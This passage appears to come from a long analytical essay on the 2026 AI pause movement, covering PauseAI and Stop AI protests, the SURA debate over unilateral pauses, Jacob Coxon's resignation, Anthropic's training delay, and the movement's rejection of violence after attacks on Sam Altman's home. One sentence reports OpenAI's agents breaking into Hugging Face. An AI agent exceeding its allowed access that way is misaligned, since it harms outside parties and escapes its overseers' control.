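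The commenter thought campaigners should prepare for this but did not see it as a reason to give up. PauseAI replied that a clear demand makes tampering easier to spot, and that trained members are harder to mislead than a loose crowd. An Australian volunteer gave the example of proposing ethical investment guidelines for AI at a meeting of national chapters. Within minutes, a colleague who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could use the guidelines for this kind of sham.

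That is reassuring about PauseAI's members, but they will be a small part of any mass movement. Most of the people at the autumn rallies had not been through PauseAI's training. The better argument for involving the wider public is that people are getting angry about AI anyway. Safety campaigners who stay away will not prevent a mass movement, and they will have less say in what it asks for. Private lobbying is also vulnerable to industry influence, since companies can afford more lobbyists than campaigners can.

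### The reply from supporters of drastic action

Supporters of drastic action can point out that rallies have not slowed the companies. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, with a handful of people. Since then its members have marched, petitioned and briefed politicians, while Anthropic has come to be worth more than a trillion dollars. After PauseAI's Brussels conference, the European lawmaker Brando Benifei suggested moving towards limits on AI development above certain capability thresholds. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The suggestion and the bill are signs of political interest, but neither restricts AI development.

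Growing large enough in time is a bigger difficulty. PauseAI's turnout rose from about 300 in February to about 1,000 in November. If it kept growing at that rate, a PauseAI rally would not match the million people in Central Park until early 2031. Even the 2028 election falls just after Rehman's two years end.

Da Rui and Fournes think a shocking event could bring a sudden rush of supporters, but they do not expect steady growth. They think only a movement with organisers already in place could turn such a rush into policy. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that with ten times the money they could build a large and effective movement in under two years. In mid-2026, however, PauseAI had only enough money for four more months, and a later donation was expected to add about two.

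One commenter on PauseAI's split with its American namesake thought that a movement that behaves too well can look ineffectual or insincere. But the complaint that nothing has slowed the companies applies as much to blockades and hunger strikes as to lawful campaigning. Anthropic did delay training its next model at the end of November 2026, but this came after months of lawful rallies and a week into Elliot Callender's fast, so the timing alone doesn't show whether either kind of protest contributed.

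## Whether AI companies are opponents or possible allies

A man named Hu told Michel Justen, a writer reporting on the protest outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026, "It's conflicting because we actually like these people." Hu respected the company's staff and found them thoughtful and careful, but said that plenty of well-meaning people do serious damage because of the positions they are in, through naivety or motivated reasoning. In the essay *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes Hu and complains that the protesters went too easy on the company.

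Some of these friendships exist because the movement encouraged its members to work at the companies. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for effective altruists, spent years telling talented young people to take jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic and change things from within. Campaigners who blockade Anthropic's office may therefore be obstructing friends who took that advice.

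Some members also think it is better to have a careful company at the front of the race than not. Others think even the most careful company is not careful enough, and both groups could be right. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He thinks people's opinion of the company depends on how hard they believe it is to make AI safe. Anthropic might manage it if it mostly takes competence and good intentions, but if it takes much more, the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

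### Sincere warnings and political conduct

Many sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to promote their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. Scott Alexander, whose blog is popular with rationalists, rejects this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) because the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, some before the industry existed. Researchers with no products to promote are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent.

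Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that executives invented the danger, but a sincere executive can still be an obstacle. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against any plan that needs Sam Altman's agreement. If Altman tried to close OpenAI tomorrow, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might replace him. The supplement therefore recommends looking for plans that the heads of AI companies will probably hate.

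In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares proposed a test of a company's good faith. He was unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you would build it more safely than your rivals, but he was sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary, which means trying to end the race as well as win it.

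In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin accuses Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and of mostly not supporting SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. He urges its employees to stop deferring to its CEO, Dario Amodei, on political questions. Mowshowitz thought a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. By mid-October, however, Amodei had publicly called for a coordinated slowdown. Campaigners can therefore ally with Anthropic on a slowdown while opposing it on weak legislation.

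### The SURA dispute

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander gave the most uncompromising view of the companies a name, SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". It advises people at frontier AI companies to stop their work now and warn the public. Alexander argued against it in a post called *Against SURA*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in a long reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

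The definition covers companies, employees and countries that take seriously the problem of alignment, which is making AI pursue the goals people intend. Under this definition, such a company must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees, including those who work on safety, should quit even if they think the company is better than its competitors. A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects others, such as China, to carry on.

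Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies agree to among themselves. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C, his name for everything people might do without a global pause.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises Plan C. Under the plan, careful companies race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before a careless rival catches up. Alexander objects to SURA because it would remove the careful companies and employees before they could carry out this plan.

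He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four premises: that alignment is very likely to fail in a race, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

#### Alignment is very likely to fail in a race

An example with invented numbers shows why this premise matters so much. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving with a global pause, 50 percent in a race that includes careful companies, and 40 percent in a race without them. If the chance of a pause is 10 percent, the overall chance of survival is 54 percent. Removing the careful companies from the race would lower the overall chance of survival unless it raised the chance of a pause to at least 28 percent.

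Now suppose a race is nearly hopeless, with a 10 percent chance of survival if the careful companies take part and 8 percent if they don't. The chance of a pause would then have to rise only from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

Mowshowitz respects people who think alignment is nearly hopeless under Plan C, but he is not convinced. He agrees that a pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's best point. He mainly disagrees that SURA harms Plan C as much as Alexander thinks. He accepts that extreme versions could, but tentatively expects reasonable ones to help even if the race continues. If SURA both does that much harm to Plan C and makes a pause less likely, as Alexander thinks, no choice of numbers would justify it.

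#### Racing is wrong in itself

Some people think building something that might kill everyone is wrong whatever a rival does. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply, which compares the AI race to war and nuclear disarmament. Alexander argued that someone who hates war would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert, and that a person can want mutual nuclear disarmament without wanting one country to give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

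Pace replied with his own comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to seize power first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the armed citizens or arrest them too.

Each writer's example assumes his conclusion. No higher authority can make both armies in Alexander's Ukraine example stop, whereas the Mexican government in Pace's example can arrest both groups. The AI race currently looks more like Alexander's example, since nobody has made all the companies stop. But Pace's militia is the better comparison for the danger, because it threatens the people it promises to rescue, while Ukraine's army does not endanger all of humanity by defending the country.

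Buterin's moral objection draws on an essay from the 2010s in which Alexander wrote that violence is a "symmetric weapon", which works as well for bad people as for good ones, while honest debate favours whoever is right. Buterin thinks Plan C is also a symmetric weapon, because any company that believes it is the good one can use the same reasoning to race. OpenAI's history partly supports him. Its founders also set out to be a safer alternative to Google, and safety advocates now describe it as one of the companies that Anthropic has to stay ahead of.

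Alexander replied that he favours bargains that benefit everyone, which is why a mutual pause is his first choice. But if bargaining fails, he does not think the next step should be to press the better side to surrender. Buterin gives a good reason to distrust any company that appoints itself humanity's protector, but distrusting Anthropic does not stop the companies trailing it.

#### Racing uses up valuable time

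Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, suspects that OpenAI would be less interested in recursive self-improvement if Anthropic were less interested in it. If so, Anthropic's progress speeds up its rivals and leaves everyone less time to prepare.

In *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that careful companies can monitor their models closely, or delay a risky one, only if they are ahead. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason than most protesters to want an immediate stop.

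Plan C and Decker's argument both depend on the lead being long enough to use. CA23 (2026), a LessWrong writer, estimates in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. Researchers would then have a few weeks to solve a problem they have not solved in decades, though they would have far more capable AI to help them.

#### Less extreme ways to stop

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops research that makes AI more capable and moves the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals don't pause too, it resumes training. The careful people would keep their jobs, so much of Alexander's objection would no longer apply.

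Irving also doubts that it is always easier to get a company to promise to stop if its rivals do, as Trazzi and Sheremet asked of DeepMind, than to get it to stop first. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence. A company that stopped first would avoid this problem initially, but would face the same judgement when deciding whether to resume.

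Other people want an AI company to close for good. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments could hardly ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because it feared killing everyone. Closing would send a powerful signal, but investors have strong reasons to prevent it, and since November Anthropic has had public shareholders too.

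The two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Mowshowitz thinks many actions help both plans, and that the world as a whole should prepare for both, though each person doesn't have to. Herd and cousin_it (2026) spent weeks or more revising private statements on a related question and convinced each other on many points. They published the statements as *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*

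### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A prominent resignation two months before Alexander's post tested the fourth premise, that resignations help. On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post got 159 million views and made extinction risk a central topic of conversation. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

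Coxon's post appeared moments before Newton sent out a column arguing that people should take OpenAI's recent warnings seriously. Newton conceded that AI companies are flawed messengers, because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing or of trying to shape regulation for their own benefit. Coxon was much less open to those charges. Goertzel reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest.

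But the timing also helped him. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) admits that he did not think much of the resignation at first. He writes that it became a huge national story after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A similar resignation in a quieter month might have drawn little attention.

Goertzel, who is trying to build artificial general intelligence, sees Coxon as a committed activist who went into the industry and chose his moment to leave. He thinks the press got the story backwards by describing a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. Goertzel found that Coxon had ties to the effective altruist world before he worked on a frontier model. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly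 received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of effective altruism, though Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point".

Some of this is useful, because if Coxon feared AI before he joined OpenAI, his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming inside. But Goertzel accepts that the fear "seems heartfelt" and offers no direct evidence that anyone planned the timing. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, was an early investor in Anthropic, so it is odd to see the money as part of a campaign against the company.

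Goertzel's version would also count against the strictest form of SURA. Hardly anyone would have read Coxon's warning if he had refused on principle to work at an AI company. Halberstadt (2026) makes this argument in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* If a worried researcher turns down an alignment job, someone just as talented but less worried will take it. A worried researcher who takes the job can influence decisions from inside, and resigning later carries far more weight than never having applied. Halberstadt suggests that these researchers state publicly, before they start, what would make them leave.

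That advice guards against a common weakness of trying to change a company from inside, which is that people can always find a reason to stay a little longer. Critics of alignment work say that the work itself speeds companies up, because a company has to make a model behave well enough before it can release it. The advice does not address this objection.

Coxon's case can't settle the dispute over safety staff, because he worked on making models more capable. Anthropic lost no alignment researcher when he left, so his departure did little harm to Alexander's Plan C. The resignation clearly raised awareness, but Anthropic still listed on the stock market ten weeks later. The resignation did put public pressure on Amodei. Soares writes that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei that month whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon and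 insisted that the concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

### A protest too friendly to Anthropic?

Coxon joined the crowd outside Anthropic on the day of the listing. Some signs made ordinary demands, such as "regulate AI now". Others would have confused a passer-by. Tadepalli lists "What did METR see?", which makes sense only to someone who knows that METR, an outside evaluator, had reviewed the company. Another sign, addressed to Anthropic, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!", then grabbed the microphone again to explain that this meant RSI (recursive self-improvement).

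Tadepalli thought the signs treated Anthropic as a friend who had let everyone down, and worried that a reporter would see "a family squabble". The New York protesters were more clearly hostile to the company. Outside Nasdaq, they held signs reading "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and chanted that the listing had "got to go" (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*).

The San Francisco protesters' message came across better than Tadepalli feared. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reported that they had come to denounce the company's race towards ever more powerful models. The organisers' invitation, Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, set out Anthropic's revenue year by year and accused the company of "gambling with our lives".

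Tadepalli's best argument comes from the 2022 graduate student strike at the University of California, which he helped organise. Nearly every student he talked to wanted to protest against the university, but most liked their own supervisors and were afraid of hurting the relationship. The organisers explained, without softening their message, that the dispute was collective and not personal. The professors he talked to understood, and he expects worried Anthropic employees to understand too.

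The comparison supports his point about manners. People can usually tell an attack on their employer from an attack on themselves, especially when the protesters take care to separate the two. But the students wanted the university to pay them more and carry on, and their supervisors could sympathise without giving up their own work. Many Anthropic researchers build the systems that the protesters want to stop, and own shares whose value depends on those systems, so they would lose far more by agreeing. The students could also withhold their labour, so they didn't depend on their supervisors' goodwill. The crowd outside Anthropic lacked that leverage unless employees joined it.

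Raemon went to the protest with Anthropic's employees in mind. He thought they felt that campaigners overgeneralized about them. When told that they think alignment is easy, they answer that they are working very hard on it because they know it isn't. He believes them, but thinks the problem is so hard that the company's whole strategy is unworkable.

Raemon understands from conversations with some employees that Anthropic's strategy is close to Plan C. The company would race to build the most powerful AI it can still align, then use that AI to improve the world's position. He compares Anthropic's confidence that it can stop at the right point to the usual optimism of founders. That optimism normally does little harm, because a company that misses an impossible goal may still build something valuable, but an equally large mistake with AI could be fatal.

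He says employees need a very strong reason to keep doing their ordinary jobs instead of using their time and social capital to argue with their leaders or ask politicians for laws that would stop every company from pursuing RSI. This gives sympathetic employees an option short of resigning, and unlike SURA, it uses the access they already have.

### Amodei's advice and the training delay

Jasmine Sun wrote in the New York Times on 18 November that anxious staff were already asking whether Anthropic should stop training better frontier models, even without a guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. In the passage Tadepalli quotes, Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. He said the company could pace itself "without shooting itself in the foot".

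The advice suggests that Amodei thought some of his staff were listening to "outside activists". It doesn't show that protests had changed their minds, since the phrase could as easily mean the friends and bloggers who had been arguing about SURA for weeks.

Twelve days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

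This was a unilateral pause, though a very limited one. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. But it shows that Anthropic's leaders thought they could hold back a major training run on their own without ruining the company's position. That makes it harder for them to argue that any unilateral pause would be self-defeating, although a company that can withstand a six-week pause may not be able to withstand a year-long one.

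The protests may not have prompted the announcement, although it came 11 days after the listing-day blockade and a week into Elliot Callender's fast. Amodei was already talking about pacing the company before either began, if Sun's account is right, and had called publicly for a slowdown more than a month earlier. Companies also plan large training runs well in advance. Anthropic had just declared that it met its own threshold for AI that automates AI research, and it had finished selling its shares, so a delay could no longer disturb the sale.

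Amodei denied that an incident had caused the delay, but worried employees, Coxon's resignation or months of criticism may still have influenced him. If protesters did influence him, he would have little reason to credit them publicly. Dated records of when Anthropic first considered the delay, and who asked for it, would be much better evidence than the order of public events.

### How to tell whether protests move staff

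According to the prospectus passage that Ban RSI quotes, people "within our organization" have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risks. Together with Sun's report and Coxon's resignation, this is good evidence that some employees are worried, but they may have been worried before anyone protested.

Resignations would be more informative if several people said a protest had influenced them, or if departures rose after protests at one company but not at similar companies where there were no protests. An independent group could survey staff anonymously before and after a protest, asking whether they support a pause and whether they had raised the subject with managers. The group would have to keep track of people who left, because if the most sympathetic employees quit, the remaining staff would look more hostile even if nobody had changed their mind.

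If a protest alienated employees, those who used to discuss risks with outside researchers might stop, or worried staff might start defending the company against its critics. Raemon's impression that employees feel misrepresented is slight evidence of this, but he was describing their reaction to years of argument, not to a blockade. Managers might also tell staff not to speak to protesters, and the staff's silence would look like alienation to outsiders.

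Answering Tadepalli's question about tone requires comparing friendly and hostile protests at the same company. The two crowds on 19 November don't allow that comparison, because the angrier one was in New York, across the country from most of the employees Raemon hoped to persuade.

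## Whether belief in extinction risk commits people to drastic action

Some Anthropic employees fear that AI could kill everyone and still go to work there. Many researchers and campaigners share the fear and have never blocked a door or missed a meal over it. To some onlookers, the gap that Pho described between urgency and drastic measures proves that something is wrong with the belief or the believers. Their argument usually arrives as a taunt, but it has a structure:

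1. Someone who believes AI may soon kill everyone should accept great personal cost to prevent it.
2. Most people who say they believe this have not accepted great personal cost.
3. So most of them are insincere, timid or mistaken.

Critics try to discredit belief in extinction risk by arguing that it commits people to drastic action. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), Mowshowitz collected examples that followed an attack on Sam Altman's home in April. One critic told people who predict the death of all children but condemn violence to "have the courage of your convictions". Another said believers who would not use violence were cowards who "believe in nothing". Mowshowitz sees the argument as a trap, because critics can treat believers as a menace if they support violence and ignore them if they oppose it.

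Activists recruit people for blockades by arguing that belief in extinction risk commits them to drastic action. Guido Reichstadter and Stop AI's organiser both urged people who already accepted the danger to act on that belief. Critics use the same premise because they want people to drop the belief.

### Testing the premises

The first premise leaves out several conditions that a commenter listed on the forum post *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*. The act would have to change whether or when the disaster happens, its targets would have to be able to influence the outcome, and it could not cause a backlash that made the disaster more likely. The commenter was writing about violence, but a hunger strike or a blockade also has to help more than it harms. A more careful premise is that believers should make great sacrifices if doing so would lower the risk more than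 anything else they could do. Someone can fully accept that premise and still not join a blockade because they doubt that blockades work.

People also disagree about how much anyone must sacrifice for others. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and most people who know this give little or nothing to prevent it, but nobody concludes that they don't believe in malaria. Extinction would kill the believers and their children too, so a critic could argue that even selfish people should act. But one person's efforts barely change that person's own chance of survival. A month-long fast that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would probably leave a selfish striker worse off, because the fast itself is more dangerous than that.

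The second premise is true of drastic action but less clearly true of personal sacrifice. Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic, and Laiba Rehman put her degree on hold. Believers who helped the AI companies are better evidence for the critics. Salon (2024) pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about extinction, put $25 million into Anthropic and led a $124 million funding round to help it get started. A critic in Mowshowitz's collection mocked campaigners for paying AI companies $200 a month.

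This version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because believers would only have to stop helping. That is a much smaller sacrifice than going to jail and is much less likely to cause a backlash. An investor can answer that a careful company makes the race safer, but that depends on the outcome of the SURA dispute. Someone who subscribes merely because they like the product can't make that argument, though cancelling one subscription would make almost no difference.

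The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. A month-long fast is strong evidence of sincerity because hardly any insincere campaigner would attempt one. But if sincere campaigners rarely take drastic action either, its absence is almost no evidence of insincerity. For example, if only 1 in 1,000 sincere campaigners would fast, learning that a campaigner isn't fasting should lower even odds of sincerity only to about 0.999 to 1.

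Believers' behaviour also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, mocks critics who reason that belief in extinction must be false because it might lead someone to violence. The forum post about the consistency argument is more forgiving. It calls the argument infuriating, but suggests that people have a kind of "epistemic immune system" that rejects ideas which seem likely to incite drastic acts. That habit is sensible, since many doomsday groups have demanded sacrifices and been wrong, but it would also make people slow to accept such an idea when it is true.

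### An example with numbers

Suppose an act can raise or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that shift is worth 8,000 lives on average. The expected value of the act is 8,000 multiplied by the difference between its chance of helping and its chance of doing harm. The percentages below are invented.

| Act | Chance it helps | Chance it backfires | Expected lives |
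|---|---|---|---|
| A blockade, according to a supporter | 60% | 40% | 1,600 saved |
| The same blockade, according to a sceptic | 40% | 60% | 1,600 lost |
| A year of lobbying | 30% | 5% | 2,000 saved |

The supporter and the sceptic agree about how dangerous AI is. If they also counted a thousand times as many people in future generations, the supporter's gain and the sceptic's loss would each become 1.6 million lives. Raising the stakes never turns a loss into a gain. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares making the same point, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Even the supporter should choose lobbying here if there is time for only one of the two.

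High stakes do affect how much a person should be willing to suffer, because a week in jail is equally unpleasant whatever it is for. If only 100 people were in danger, the supporter's blockade would save 0.00002 lives on average, which would not be worth an afternoon. If everyone is in danger, it would save 1,600 lives on average, which is well worth a week in jail. Wynd Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail therefore makes sense if she is right about the danger and about the blockade.

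A short deadline can change which tactic is better. If humanity had only two years left and laws took longer to pass, the chance that lobbying helps might fall from 30 percent to 10 percent. Lobbying would then save 400 lives on average, and the supporter's blockade would be the better choice. This is the activists' best reply, though a short deadline also leaves less time for a blockade to attract a crowd.

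People who put the risk of extinction at 99 percent still have something to lose, though some might also argue otherwise because a mistake can't raise that risk by more than one percentage point. A shift of one in a million is far smaller than that, so it could still raise or lower the risk, and the remaining 1 percent is all the hope they have.

Yudkowsky would object to simply adding up small improvements. He argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. In his view, people survive only if governments stop dangerous AI everywhere. He may be too dismissive of delay, which is useful if researchers or diplomats use the extra time. If he is right, though, a blockade matters almost entirely for its effect on politics rather than for the hours of work it prevents.

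### Why most believers do not take drastic action

Uncertainty probably explains much of the gap between belief in extinction risk and drastic action. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 percent and the danger decades away has good reason to worry, but much less reason to chain a door than Kaufmyn, who saw a credible risk within three years. People who agree about the danger also disagree about tactics, as they did over Reichstadter's first fast.

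Many people may also be more useful doing other work, which economists would call their comparative advantage. A lawyer who can draft a treaty gives up more by spending a month in jail than someone with no special skill. The movement has long steered people toward such work, through career advice and what Transformer calls its "inside game". But comparative advantage doesn't explain why so few students with a free summer take part, and it doesn't always excuse the experts. Police arrested James Hansen, then one of NASA's leading climate scientists, at a protest against coal mining in West Virginia in 2009. His expertise made the arrest more newsworthy, and he went back to work afterwards.

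Weakness of will probably also keeps some people from drastic action, although the best evidence for it comes from other parts of life. Smokers who know that cigarettes may kill them often carry on smoking. Someone can likewise worry a great deal about AI and still not want to sleep on a pavement in protest. The critic's word "timid" fairly describes some of these people, but their timidity does not make them wrong about AI.

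There is better evidence that drastic action draws social disapproval. Some people who shared Reichstadter's fears were appalled by his first fast, and a person who expects that reaction from friends has a strong reason to avoid such action. Doug McAdam found that ties to other participants mattered more than conviction in determining who took part in Freedom Summer, which is also strong evidence against the consistency argument.

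Ties to AI companies are easy to find in this movement. Some believers work at the companies, own shares in them or, like Hu outside Anthropic, feel torn about protesting against people they like. Such ties may discourage protest directly or lead people to judge the companies more kindly. If ties matter a lot, worried academics with no connection to the companies should be more willing to join blockades than worried people with friends there. A survey could check this by asking both groups how likely they think extinction is and what they are prepared to do about it.

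### Why the movement rejects violence

The most extreme form of the consistency argument is that people who really believed in extinction risk would attack those they thought were about to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's longest recent answer is *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he posted three days after the attack on Altman's home.

He argues that illegal violence would not stop AI from killing everyone. He writes that if the head of Google DeepMind had a change of heart and tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. If one country had no data centres, another could still build the AI that kills everyone. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was. One reader thought the comparison would not persuade anyone tempted by violence, because such a person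 believes that AI executives are part of the cause. The reader suggested comparing it instead to bombing nuclear power plants to end cancer, which captures the mistake better.

Yudkowsky wants governments to sign a treaty banning further progress towards superintelligence. The advanced chips used for AI would go into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He admits this relies on force. If a country built an illegal data centre and diplomacy failed, he thinks other states should be willing to destroy it with a conventional airstrike. He has apologised for an earlier remark about a treaty that involved the use of nuclear weapons.

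Critics say that someone who would accept an airstrike has no grounds for condemning a firebomb. Yudkowsky answers that people can learn what a law forbids and avoid the punishment, but they can't predict or avoid a stranger's attack. Only states could apply such a law everywhere, which he thinks survival requires. "Let Sam Altman have no fear of violence beyond that," he writes, referring to the lawful force that would apply to everyone.

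Some readers doubted that states deserve this trust. One pointed out that the English Parliament fought Charles I to defend rules he was breaking. Another asked what people should do if the law fails to act. A third replied that political violence is useful only where people lack alternatives such as elections. Campaigners for an AI ban can still vote, lobby and persuade, and even a successful uprising in one country would not stop AI development in others.

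People who argue that violence doesn't work can sound as if they would use it if it did. Mowshowitz avoids this by writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He thinks campaigners talk about effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is wrong. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI, he pointed to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, where he argues that people are very good at convincing themselves that they are the exception, so they should keep to rules against serious harm even when breaking one seems to be for the best.

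A firm rule against violence can stop someone who has wrongly concluded that violence would help, which is especially valuable in a large movement. Suppose 1,000 believers each consider violence on their own, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of them makes it is over 99 percent.

The movement's other reason for rejecting violence is that it can backfire. Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements succeed more often and that violent factions lose public sympathy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read about real or invented protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect, while violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish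 from zero. These experiments suggest that violent protest fails to gain the support that peaceful protest can, but they don't show that it reduces existing support.

The public reaction to the April attack was also mixed. Mowshowitz saw Instagram comments cheering it on from people with no evident interest in extinction risk. But those commenters were not offering to help with a treaty, and the attack hindered people who were working on one. Holly Elmore told Fortune that she was travelling to Washington to prepare for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she had to answer questions about the attacker, whom she didn't know.

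### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Shortly before 11 a.m. on 21 November 2025, police received a call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's San Francisco offices. According to Fortune, callers said Sam Kirchner had threatened to go to several of those offices and "murder people". *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces WIRED's account, which includes an unconfirmed allegation on police radio that the man might have bought weapons. OpenAI told staff to stay inside. Later that day, a senior member of its security team said there was no sign of an active threat.

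Stop AI, which had already expelled Kirchner, also warned the major AI companies about him. No attack took place, and since the group knew of no specific threat, it's unclear whether he ever threatened OpenAI's staff. Stop AI ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found this badly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had feared for their safety, and it does seem out of place in the statement.

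Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, setting fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. In the Associated Press report *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) name the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Authorities say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. They also say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

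Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with firearm and explosives offences. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that he also faces a charge of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty to that charge. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported in June that police were investigating whether he had help.

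Other incidents that spring had less to do with extinction, or nothing. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted gunfire two days after the firebombing as a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI said it was unrelated and that nothing suggested anyone was targeting his home. Days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified the councillor as Ron Gibson, who had backed a plan for a data centre in his district.

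*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), described further threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for what he claimed was a theft. Critics of the industry have also received threats. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said an investor had called for violence against him.

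After the firebombing, the Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but the group said he had no other role. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. They banned him after the attack.

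Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had also joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He got "a firm 'yes'" and stopped posting. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, told Fortune that the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That may be true of some frightened people, but neither group drew Moreno-Gama into its peaceful work.

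### Whether alarming rhetoric contributed

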